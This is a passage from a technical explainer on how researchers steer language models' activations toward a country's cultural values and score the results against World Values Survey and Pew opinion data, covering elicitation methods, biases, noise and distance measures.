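# Evaluating cultural activation steering against cross-national values surveys

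## Activation steering and the surveys it is scored against

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior without changing its weights, the parameters set during training. Researchers add a steering vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Cultural activation steering aims to move a model's answers on topics such as religion, family, authority and trust toward the answers people give in a target country. To check whether the answers moved in the right direction, researchers compare them with that country's responses to large cross-national surveys, mainly the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys.

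The work starts from the observation that an unsteered model already answers more like people in some countries than in others. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, put survey questions to a model from the AI company Anthropic and found its answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found a similar lean in six more recent models, which it compared with 66 countries and regions. When the models stated a percentage for each answer option, with no steering toward any country, all six were closest to the United States.

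### Building a steering vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. These vectors pass through a series of layers, each of which computes an update from them and adds it back in. The running vector is called the residual stream, or the "hidden state" in many papers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Changing a vector at a middle layer therefore affects every later layer and the answer.

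To build a vector for a cultural value, a researcher needs pairs of texts that differ in that value and as little else as possible. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) uses short dilemmas with two possible answers. In one, a company is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the reader has to support or oppose the change. A language model drafted the dilemmas, and the researchers picked 600 by hand, using half to build vectors and half to test them.

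Each dilemma in the building half yields two texts: the situation followed by the answer at one pole of a value axis (secular, say) and the same situation followed by the answer at the other pole (traditional). The researchers run both texts through the model and record the activations at a given layer, a⁺ for one and a⁻ for the other. Then they subtract, and average the differences over all n pairs:

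v = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Most of the work happens in the averaging. The difference within any one pair also reflects whatever else separates the two sentences, such as length, tone or a stray mention of a manager. Over hundreds of pairs those accidents should roughly cancel, while the contrast in values points the same way every time and survives. (If the traditional answers happen to be longer or more polite across the whole set, the vector picks that up too, and averaging does nothing about it.)

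When the model later works through a new question, the researchers replace its vector h at the chosen layer with

h' = h + αv

where α, the steering coefficient, sets the strength of the push. Suppose the vectors had only two components. With h = (1.0, 0.5), v = (0.4, −0.2) and α = 0.5, the steered vector is (1.2, 0.4). Real models use thousands of components, but the operation is the same addition. A negative α pushes toward the opposite pole. All of this requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers can only do it to models whose weights are public. Dang and colleagues used three small ones, of three to four billion parameters.

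That leaves the layer and α to choose. To choose the layer, Dang and colleagues steered each one in turn at α = 0.2 and measured how far the model's preference between the two answers shifted. The effect was concentrated in a narrow band: layers 16 to 19 of the 36 in Alibaba's Qwen model, 12 to 15 of the 34 in Google's Gemma, and 8, 9, 11 and 12 of the 28 in Meta's Llama. They steered only at those four layers, partly because they suspected that steering every layer would make the model's output incoherent.

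The paired texts contain no country names, so v points from traditional toward secular values in general rather than toward a particular country such as Denmark or Vietnam. For the runs that combined the vector with a country prompt (an instruction to answer as a person from a named country), the researchers used the target country's position in the World Values Survey to choose α. They built a provisional vector from 180 dilemmas, tested values of α between 0 and 0.6 on another 120, and kept the one that brought the model closest to that position. They then rebuilt the vector from all 300 dilemmas. Above 0.6, the model's position hardly changed further and its text became less fluent.

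The survey therefore supplies both the target for tuning α and the standard for judging the result. The test dilemmas are new, but the country's position is the same one used in tuning. A close fit shows that some steering strength moves the model near that position. This is much weaker than showing that the model contains an accurate picture of the country for steering to bring out.

### The World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys

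Ronald Inglehart of the University of Michigan started the World Values Survey in 1981 as an outgrowth of the European Values Study. National teams repeat it about every five years with a common questionnaire, and it has reached more than 120 societies. Evaluations in this field mostly use Wave 7 (2017 to 2022). The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, the German social science archive, lists 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories for that wave, but the number depends on the release. *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova, 2024) gives 57 countries for the same wave, and the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* page records a last update in April 2024 that added India and Uzbekistan.

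According to the World Values Survey's record of the wave, the target population in each country is everyone aged 18 or over who has lived there in a private household for the past six months, whatever their citizenship or language. Teams had to use probability sampling, which selects people at random with odds that can be calculated. They needed an effective sample of 1,200 people, or 1,000 where the population is under two million, or at least 1,500 in large, varied countries such as China, Russia and Brazil. Effective sample size is the size of the simple random sample that would give the same precision, so the actual number of respondents usually has to be higher. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay planned smaller samples than the rules required.

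With an effective sample of 1,200, a survey share near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. A steered model that is two points from the survey figure may already be as close as the survey can measure.

Most respondents answered an interviewer face to face. In Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States, the teams used web, postal or telephone interviews. Each team had to provide the questionnaire in every language that at least 15% of the population speaks.

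The answer scales vary widely across items. The trust question offers two answers, that most people can be trusted or that one has to be very careful. The happiness question has four steps, and the questions on homosexuality and abortion use a ten-point scale from never justifiable to always justifiable. The question on whether employers should put their own nationals ahead of immigrants when jobs are scarce has five steps of agreement. Apart from "don't know", nearly all of these options have a natural order, and how to treat that order is one of the main disagreements about measurement. Some researchers have discarded it. Choenni and colleagues, for example, tested models on 237 fill-in-the-blank sentences, each with two candidate words, that Arora and colleagues had derived from the survey's questions. To compare the results with the human answers, Choenni and colleagues merged "very important"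 and "important" into a single answer.

Pew's Global Attitudes surveys are more centralised than the World Values Survey. According to Durmus and colleagues, staff at the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, choose the topics, questions, countries and samples, and hire local firms to do the interviewing. Like the World Values Survey, Pew aims for nationally representative probability samples, and supervisors re-check a portion of the interviews. Many Pew questions are about current events, whereas the World Values Survey covers the same broad values decade after decade. Pew has asked whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union, whether American troops should leave Iraq, and, in Hungary only, how well Viktor Orbán is handling refugees. The response scales tend to be short, such as four steps from "very big problem" to "not a problem at all".

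### How the surveys became benchmarks

Opinion polls became tests of language models in 2023, when *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the OpinionQA dataset. It draws on a different Pew survey, the American Trends Panel, whose members all live in the United States. The dataset holds 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls, with the answers of the whole panel and of 60 demographic groups. For each question, the paper calculates a response distribution, which is the share of answers on each option, weighted to correct for kinds of people the poll reached too often or too rarely.

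Santurkar and colleagues described OpinionQA as a probe and asked developers not to optimise for it indiscriminately, since an exact match to American opinion may not be desirable. Tuning α against a survey is in tension with that advice. OpinionQA is no use for scoring a model steered toward Vietnam, but work on simulating American respondents still relies on it. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) includes an item on how safe from crime people think their community is. A simulated group has to reproduce figures such as those for respondents who gave their religion as "nothing in particular", of whom 25.8% chose "very safe" and 55.7% "somewhat safe".

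GlobalOpinionQA, from Durmus and colleagues, applied the idea across countries. Its 2,556 questions include 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from Wave 7 of the World Values Survey. For each question and country, it stores the share of those answering who chose each option. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) reports 138 countries in the original dataset. That figure may count country labels rather than distinct countries, because the published data file, *llm global opinions*, has separate entries for India's current national sample, its old national sample and a non-national one.

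The file also contains at least one plainly faulty row. The question is whether overwhelming military force is the best way to defeat terrorism, but the nine answer options come from four different questions. Apart from 1% "don't know", Sweden's recorded answers concern international cooperation on coronavirus and whether to compromise with other countries. A model that answers the question as worded will therefore appear very unlike Swedish respondents on that row. One bad row among 2,556 hardly matters, but there may be others, so the file is worth checking before use.

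By 2026, researchers mostly use subsets of GlobalOpinionQA. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses a processed set of 2,088 questions and 28,763 question–country pairs, or about 14 countries per question. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) uses 969 questions and 15 countries, one of which has only 42 usable items, and includes a warning that its reported values are not comparable with other evaluations on the same dataset. A GlobalOpinionQA score means little without a description of the subset used.

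Other groups use the World Values Survey directly instead of the combined dataset. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, removed questions about personal experience or facts and kept 144 about opinions, for all 66 countries and regions. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses 101 questions and 13 countries to test country prompts on four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

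### From ten survey items to a point on the map

Dang and colleagues use far fewer items than that because their target is a point on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The map places each country on two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. Ten measures from the survey, on the scales that Dang and colleagues list, determine each country's position.

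| Axis | What the item measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | Importance of God in one's life | 1 to 10 |
| | Obedience and faith, or independence, as qualities for children | −2 to 2 |
| | Whether abortion is justifiable | 1 to 10 |
| | National pride | 1 to 4 |
| | Whether more respect for authority would be good | 1 to 3 |
| Survival to self-expression | Priority on security or on self-expression | 1 to 3 |
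| | Happiness | 1 to 4 |
| | Whether homosexuality is justifiable | 1 to 10 |
| | Willingness to sign a petition | 1 to 3 |
| | Trust in other people | 1 to 2 |

The row on children combines several answers. Respondents pick desirable qualities from a list, and the score is the number of picks for independence and determination minus the number for obedience and religious faith.

The construction begins with each country's average on each item. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated measures, then looks at which averages rise and fall together across countries. Countries where God matters a great deal also tend to reject abortion and to show strong national pride, so those items end up on one axis. A further step, varimax rotation, turns the axes so that each item counts heavily toward one and little toward the other. A country's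 coordinate on an axis is then a weighted sum,

coordinate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀

where each z is the country's average on an item, put on a common scale, and each w is the weight of that item on that axis. To place a model on the map, researchers need an estimate of its average answer on all ten items, and they apply the same weights.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that the two axes explain about 71% of the variance between societies, a large share for only two dimensions, with correlations above 0.9 from one wave to the next. This is variance between national averages, so the map does not show disagreement within a country. The World Values Survey Association reports that countries have kept their positions relative to one another since the early 1980s, but that populations drift toward the secular and self-expressive corner as they grow richer and better educated. A target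 taken from Wave 7 therefore represents a country's position at the time of that wave.

### Average, distribution, individual

Two studies can both report that a model "matches" Mexico and mean different things. In their literature review, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that any such claim has to specify what the model should do with human disagreement and whose answers count as the reference. For cultural steering, the choice is between matching a country's average, its whole response distribution, or its individual people.

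The cultural map compares averages. On the ten-point abortion item, a country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 10 has an average of 5.5, and so does a country where half answer 5 and half answer 6. As far as this item goes, the two countries have the same place on the map. A model can therefore match a deeply divided country's position exactly by giving only middling answers.

GlobalOpinionQA compares a model's distribution over answers with the distribution of survey responses. One question offers a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested assigned a probability of 1.35% to a strong economy, while 41.2% of Americans chose it. The model and the American respondents both favored democracy, but the model's probability for the economy was about 40 percentage points below the American share.

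A model can match the national distribution of answers exactly and still make large errors about groups within the country. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' shares gets the national share exactly right, at 50%, but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

Scoring models against individuals' answers can rank them differently than scoring them against the distribution of answers. In one item from *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, 59.4% of people in the American Midwest favour the death penalty for murder and 40.6% oppose it. A model that always answers "favour" agrees with 59.4% of them but gets the distribution wrong. A model that answers at random in the Midwestern proportions matches the distribution, but agrees with a randomly chosen Midwesterner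 only about 52% of the time (0.594² + 0.406²).

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares the majority answer from repeated runs of each of ten models with every individual respondent's answer before averaging the scores over groups of people. WorldValuesBench, a test built from Wave 7, falls between individual and country-level comparison. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a test in which the model predicts a rating from demographic attributes. The compact version uses continent, type of residential area and education level, which together describe a group of people rather than an individual.

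A steering vector with one α per country gives the model no information to distinguish two Vietnamese respondents. Dang and colleagues aim only to match the average, which is the least demanding of these targets and the one they directly optimise when choosing α.

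## Turning a steered model's answers into a response distribution

People in a country answer survey questions differently, so its response distribution gives the share who chose each answer, such as 65% for "very important". A language model has no respondents to count, so researchers need a procedure for producing shares from it, and the result depends heavily on which procedure they choose.

The World Values Survey asks how important family is in a person's life and offers four answers: (A) very important, (B) rather important, (C) not very important and (D) not at all important. *Speak vs. Know* uses this question to show the output of two of the procedures. Its figures only illustrate the format, but they are enough to follow one question through all four procedures.

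### Four ways of getting shares out of a model

The most common procedure uses option-token probabilities. The researcher ends the prompt where the answer letter should come, looks up the model's probability for each of the four letters, and rescales the four numbers to sum to one. In the illustration, A gets 0.21, B 0.65, C 0.10 and D 0.04. This takes only one run of the model, but the developer has to expose the probabilities, which commercial services rarely do, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values.

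Chat models often start their answers with a few words instead of an option letter, so the first token is a poor indicator of the option they choose. Using survey questions from OpinionQA, *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities do not match the answers that chat models write out, and *Look at the Text* (2024) shows the same mismatch in Meta's Llama 2 chat model. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes two possible fixes. Researchers can restrict the model's output to the option labels, or they can write the opening words of its answer ("My answer is") and read the token that follows.

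Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times with randomness switched on and counting the answers. If the model always replies with a bare letter, the shares over many runs approach the option-token probabilities, adjusted for the temperature setting T. This adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1, about 65% of runs return B. That share rises to about 78% at T = 0.7, and at T = 0 every run returns B. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) sampled five answers per question at T = 0.7, so their shares come in steps of 20 percentage points. They also tried five paraphrases of the prompt instead of five identical runs.

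A variant that takes less compute has the model write out 30 answers in one reply, as a string of letters. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, calculated that even 30 draws from the true human distribution would put 11.5% of answers on the wrong option on average.

The third procedure asks the model to state what percentage of the group would choose each answer. In the illustration, it replies 40% for A, 35% for B, 15% for C and 10% for D. A is now the most popular answer, whereas B was the most popular when measured by option tokens. The third procedure works with any model that can write text.

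Dang and colleagues used the fourth, forced choices in everyday scenarios. Family is not among their ten items, so take an invented dilemma: a woman has the offer of a promotion in a distant city, and her parents want her to stay nearby. Option A is to stay and option B is to go. The researcher reads the model's raw scores (logits) for the letters A and B and computes

P = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂))

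where z₁ belongs to the answer at the pole of interest, here staying. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, P is 0.73. Dang and colleagues average P over many dilemmas and stretch the average linearly onto the survey item's own scale. On a four-step scale where 4 means "very important", 0.73 becomes 1 + 3 × 0.73 = 3.19. The result is a single number with no distribution over the four answers behind it, which is all the cultural map needs.

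### Why a model's uncertainty is not a share of people

An option-token probability of 0.65 for B means that one run at T = 1 has a 65% chance of returning B. This need not match the share of simulated people who would choose B. Suppose a model has excellent information about a country where 65% of people choose B, and its training rewards the most likely answer. Asked to reply as a typical citizen, it should return B with a probability near 1. A model with no information about the country might well split its probability evenly, which would look like a faithful simulation of a divided society.

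To test whether token probabilities can be read as a response distribution, Meister and colleagues told models the bias of a coin and asked for a flip. Because the models had been given the bias, ignorance could not explain a mismatch. The probability they assigned to the letter H was often far from the stated bias. The same models came much closer when they wrote out 30 flips or stated the odds.

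Forced choices involve a different conversion, from confidence to intensity. On the ten-point question about whether homosexuality is justifiable, a P of 0.95 becomes 9.55, close to "always justifiable". A human respondent can be quite certain about a mild opinion, but the linear rescaling cannot represent that. A model that reliably picks the more tolerant option in every dilemma scores at the tolerant extreme, however mild the dilemmas are.

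### What models state about a group and how they answer as its members

Meister and colleagues measured how much this matters on real survey data by having five models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Opus, reproduce the answers of American demographic groups, national samples from GlobalOpinionQA, and American readers rating books. The error is the share of answers that would have to move to a different option to match the human distribution. GPT-4's error was 22.9% with stated percentages, 27.8% with the 30-letter string and 55.0% with option-token probabilities. A baseline that gives every option an equal share had an error of 36.3%.

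A researcher who relied on option-token probabilities would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 provided no useful information about these groups, partly because the probabilities concentrate on one or two options. Flattening them with a higher temperature brought GPT-4 down to 27.3% but barely helped Llama 3 70B, which went from 49.5% to 46.9%.

Meister and colleagues call the 30-letter string's extra error, compared with the stated percentages, the knowledge-to-simulation gap. It ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Opus. They also had crowd workers guess the answers for the two American datasets. The crowd's error was 25.0%, against 20.4% for GPT-4's stated percentages. The researchers did not find GPT-4's lower error encouraging, because people are known to be bad at guessing the views of the other political party.

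Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same gap. In 2026, *Speak vs. Know* asked three open models to answer as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions, then compared the option-token probabilities with the percentages the models stated. The most likely answer differed between the two on 37% of World Values Survey questions. A model can thus state a distribution very close to Mexico's but give an answer that contradicts it when asked to respond as a Mexican.

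In that comparison, the stated percentages were no better for identifying a country's most popular answer, but their spread was closer to that of human answers. *Speak vs. Know* measures spread by normalized entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. With no country in the prompt, the stated percentages had entropies between 0.83 and 0.87, and the option tokens had entropies between 0.17 and 0.51. Human answers averaged 0.77.

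A nearly even spread of answers can also get a misleadingly high score. The percentages stated by OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, matched Mongolia more closely than all but one of the 66 countries, even though OLMo's training data contain almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers are spread quite evenly, so giving every option an equal share scored 0.863 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. OLMo scored 0.888, an improvement of only 0.025. For the United States, equal shares scored 0.800 and OLMo scored 0.892, an improvement of 0.092.

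The paper's remedy is a weighted average of the two distributions, with weights that mostly preserve the top answer from the option tokens. Across six models and three datasets, agreement on the top answer rose from 71.6% to 95.6%, while the error against human answers rose from 28.8% to 33.8%. That may be a sensible compromise for predicting surveys, but it is an odd way to describe a steered model, because no run of the model produces the averaged distribution.

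Kambhatla and colleagues found a similar ranking of methods on 40 World Values Survey questions. Averaged over five models, with 100 as a perfect match, stated percentages scored 74.6 and both kinds of repeated sampling scored about 54. The researchers then fitted a regression that corrects a model's response shares using human answers to other questions, and all three methods rose to about 81. Nine of the fifteen corrected scores behind those averages are exactly 80.3, although the uncorrected scores for those nine ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. The most likely explanation is that the regression often returned nearly the same output regardless of the model's original shares. If so, we can learn little about the models from the methods' agreement after correction, and we can't conclude that the methods had differed only in calibration.

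### Which procedures a steering vector can affect

Steering research gives some reason to expect a vector to act directly on option-token probabilities. At the last layer, a token's score is a weighted sum of the components of the residual stream, so adding αv to the stream changes each token's score by a fixed amount proportional to α. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves a result of this form in a simplified model. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) argues more generally that steering shifts the log odds of one behavior over another by a constant, and reports the S-shaped response this predicts in models steered toward personas.

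If that holds for survey answers, how much steering changes an answer's probability depends on what that probability was before steering. Adding 1 to the log odds moves an answer from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. A model with very lopsided probabilities will therefore look resistant to steering even when the vector shifts its scores as much as it does in a more balanced model.

None of the papers above applies all four procedures to the same steered model, so this comparison is inference. Forced choices and option tokens should show even a small effect of steering, because both are computed directly from the model's scores. Repeated sampling at T = 1 should show it too, but with added sampling noise. At T = 0, the answer should stay the same until steering raises another option's score above it, and then every run should change at once.

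It is unclear how steering would affect stated percentages. The model is writing numbers that describe a population, and a vector built from the contrast between secular and traditional choices has no obvious connection to the number that belongs after "Vietnam, option B". Steering could still shift the percentages, garble their format, or leave them unchanged while the model's own answers move. In the last case, steering would have changed how the model replies without changing its estimate of the country. This would be easy to check by asking for percentages with the vector on and off. Until someone does, stated percentages are a risky way to score a steered model, even though they come closest to human answers in unsteered models.

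How researchers build the vector also matters. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) cites earlier work in which vectors built from bare answer letters carried over to free text only to a limited extent. Dang and colleagues built theirs from the full wording of each option, which should help, but they measured the effect on cultural position from the model's choice of A or B. Their result applies to choices between two given options and doesn't establish whether the same vector changes what the model writes about religion or family in its own words.

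### Option order

Models favor some answers because of their position or label. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for half of its samples, converted those answers back to the original scale, and compared the averages of the two halves. The averages differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly two steps on a ten-point question, and the shift was always toward the options listed later.

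Other experiments find the opposite bias. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose among ten responses to a dilemma, each written to reflect a different cultural region. The study balanced the order almost perfectly, and position effects were negligible overall, but a mild preference for the first position remained. When models picked the Confucian Asian response, it was listed first 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance. *GYROval* reviews earlier work and concludes that the size of the bias is well established but its direction is still disputed. It also distinguishes a preference for a position from a preference for a label such as "A". One study it cites found the label preference in 43 models, even after shuffling the options.

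Dang and colleagues randomly assigned the two poles to A and B in each trial, which deals with both problems on average. If a model puts 80% probability on A regardless of content, P is 0.8 in about half of the dilemmas and 0.2 in the rest, so the mean is close to 0.5 and the bias becomes noise. Running every dilemma in both orders would remove the noise too, but would take twice as many runs.

Averaging over orders can also recover information. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that models choose by position when they are indifferent between two options and the answer format has no way to record this. In its experiments, preference models predicted held-out choices better when they were fitted to answers from both orders. A P near 0.5 may therefore indicate indifference if it is averaged over both orders, but may be uninformative if it comes from only one.

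### Refusals and mid-scale answers

When Dang and colleagues asked survey questions directly, Llama's refusal rate rose from 10% with a short country prompt to 30% with a detailed one. Qwen gave a 5 or 6 out of 10 in 40% of its responses. An average over such data reflects both the model's values and its reluctance to answer. A steering vector that made the model less evasive would change that average without bringing the model's values any closer to those of Danes or Indians.

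Models also refuse the questions that matter most. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 of the study's prompts. AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic speakers, refused the national pride question under all 30. The cultural map requires answers to all ten items, so neither model could be placed on it.

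Rewording a question to avoid refusals can itself make the answers less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT kept refusing the survey's wording, and this question was the least reliable of the ten. When they restored the original wording, it became the sixth least reliable, and the abortion question became the least reliable.

Option-token probabilities always yield a response distribution, even when the model would refuse to answer. Suppose A has a probability of 0.02, B has 0.01, and the remaining 0.97 is on words that would begin a refusal. After rescaling, the model appears to favor A by 67% to 33%. Reporting the option tokens' total probability before rescaling, here 0.03, would reveal the likely refusal.

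Removing the neutral option from a scale prevents a model from giving neutral answers, but it also hides whether the model would have stayed neutral if allowed. The answers show only which side it picks when it must choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model ranked some countries above others, much as *Utility Engineering* had reported. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries tied.

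### Testing stability, extrapolation and steering by prompt

That comparison was part of a larger study in which Khan and colleagues tested three assumptions behind cultural evaluations, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large at a temperature of 0.

A stability test used 180 four-point questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the presentation, either by reversing the answer scale or by asking for the answer's text instead of its number. The resulting shifts in answers were often larger than the standard deviation between 15 countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

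They also tested preferences indirectly, with 600 pairs of job application letters. The two letters in each pair expressed opposite poles of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models to explain themselves before rating the letters moved the average preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.770 on a scale from −1 to 1, but moved the average for power distance (acceptance of hierarchy) by only 0.015. This instability varies widely by topic, so a figure from one item is a poor guide to another.

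The extrapolation test measured whether matching a culture on a few dimensions predicts matching it on the rest. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by all six dimensions of Geert Hofstede's survey of national values, then regrouped them using every smaller subset. With one or two dimensions, the groupings agreed with the full one little better than chance. With more dimensions, agreement rose above 0.8, where 1 means identical groupings. Some of that rise is automatic, since five of the six dimensions already contain most of the data. Real countries behaved much like the models, so even for human populations, a match on a few items is weak evidence of a match on the others. The cultural map uses only ten items.

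The researchers steered the models with prompts rather than vectors. They had the models answer the 180 questions as people from each of the 15 countries, then compared the distance between models and humans with the distance between countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. The ratio was 1.94 with prompts that software had optimized on half of the human data. So even with the optimized prompts, a country's answers were on average closer to another country's than to those of a model imitating it.

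The ratios probably make the models look worse than they are. A country's value on a question is presumably an average over its respondents, and different countries' averages are close together, whereas a model at T = 0 answers with a single whole step of the scale. A real Brazilian's answers would also be farther from Brazil's averages than Mexico's averages are.

### Separating noise from differences between models

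Nguyen and Ahmad studied the cultural map itself. They put its ten questions to 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open ones, and split the variation for each model and question into parts. The first, σ_seed, is the standard deviation of the answers over ten runs with the same prompt and different random seeds. The second, σ_prompt, is the standard deviation over 30 versions of the prompt, in three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent each ("an average person", "a typical individual" and so on). The third, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. Their diagnostic is the noise-to-signal ratio:

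NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

When Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini rated how justifiable homosexuality is from 1 to 10, its answers varied by 1.40 across seeds and 1.51 across prompts, a total of 2.91. The models differed from each other by 2.16, which gives a ratio of 2.91 / 2.16 = 1.35. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answer is larger than the typical difference between models, so asking the question once cannot reliably place that model relative to the others.

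The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 usable cases, or 42%, and exceeded 2 in 14. The worst was 5.56, for AceGPT on abortion. Newer or larger models were not reliably steadier. GPT-4o was over the threshold on six questions of ten, and its smaller sibling GPT-4o mini on two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went over on only one, but on homosexuality 25 of 29 alternative prompts drew a different answer from the first prompt. (Its σ_seed is zero on every question because the researchers had no seed to vary, so its ratios are lower bounds.)

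Nguyen and Ahmad get the 42% by adding the sources of noise. They acknowledge that this gives a larger total than the usual rule for independent sources, which takes the square root of the sum of their squares. For Phi-3 Mini, the usual rule gives √(1.40² + 1.51²) / 2.16 = 0.95, which moves the case below the threshold. The denominator, σ_culture, also measures variation between models rather than countries, despite its name. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, σ_culture would be tiny and the ratio huge, even if every model were steady enough to tell Denmark from Vietnam. The ratio is useful for ranking models, but the spread in map positions is more informative for steering toward a country.

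Tone alone produced much of that spread. The neutral prompt introduces the respondent and asks the question, the friendly one invites honest thoughts, and the "combative" one asks for a direct and decisive answer. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries. Qwen2.5 3B never moved more than 0.11. On average, both alternative tones pushed the models toward secular and self-expressive values. A blunter prompt would therefore make steering toward Denmark look more successful and steering toward a traditional country look less successful.

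### How large a steering effect has to be

A steering experiment has an advantage over these studies because it can run the same prompt with and without the vector, so whatever the prompt adds to both runs largely cancels. The improvement must still be large relative to its own variation across prompts to show that the vector moves the model toward a country. With ten wordings, the average improvement must be at least 0.7 times the improvement's standard deviation across wordings for a 95% confidence interval to exclude zero.

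Dang and colleagues did not run this test. They computed their confidence intervals by resampling the 300 test dilemmas with the prompt held fixed, so the intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of dilemmas but not from the wording of the prompt.

Claiming that the steered model is now *near* a country requires stronger evidence, because phrasing effects don't cancel out when the model is compared with human data. The largest tone shift, 2.4 map units, is a cautious threshold for this claim. Using a vector and a detailed country prompt together, Dang and colleagues moved Qwen 2.7 to 3.2 units closer to India, Mexico and Vietnam, which exceeds the threshold. Llama's gains of 0.4 to 0.7 units are well below it and would need to be checked across wordings to distinguish them from an effect of phrasing.

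The comparison is rough because the two groups built their maps with different statistical methods, so a unit may not be the same length on both. The threshold may also be too high for forced choices. Nguyen and Ahmad recorded one whole-number answer per prompt, which can jump a full step when two options are nearly tied. A probability averaged over 300 dilemmas should move more smoothly, though the size of the difference is unknown. Tone moved one model by 0.11 and another by 2.41, so each steered model needs its own measurement.

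For single survey questions, the 0.114 from Khan and colleagues is a reasonable minimum shift, equal to about one step on a ten-point scale. A smaller shift is less than the typical difference between countries, and changes in presentation often produce one just as large. If the experiment used only one order of the options, the minimum rises to about 0.20, or nearly two steps.

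## Measuring the distance between model answers and human answers

Researchers test whether steering moved a model toward a country by reducing two sets of shares, the percentages of human and model answers that go to each option, to one number. The choice among several available measures can determine which of two models looks closer to the country. A question with four ordered options, such as the importance of family, illustrates this. Let P = (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) be the human response distribution and Q = (q₁, q₂, q₃, q₄) the model's.

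### Measures that ignore the order of the options

Total variation distance adds up the differences between the shares and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

This is the error that Meister and colleagues reported for GPT-4, the share of answers that would have to move to a different option.

Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the shares as ratios:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Kullback–Leibler divergence is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result, so a paper has to state which comes first. The divergence also has no upper limit. If 5% of people choose an option to which the model gives 0.1%, that option adds 0.05 × log₂ 50 = 0.28 bits, but only about 0.025 to the total variation distance. If the model gives the option zero probability, the divergence is infinite. Survey evaluations that sample only a few answers per question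 often estimate zero probability for some options. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off for comparisons between two language models: Kullback–Leibler divergence is unbounded and sensitive to rare outcomes, while total variation can saturate when the change is large.

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinities by comparing each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

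JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it ranges from 0 to 1 bit. Suppose the human shares are (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and the model's are (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1). Their average, M, is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). Each distribution diverges from M by 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.4) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 bits, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the two, is also 0.365 bits.

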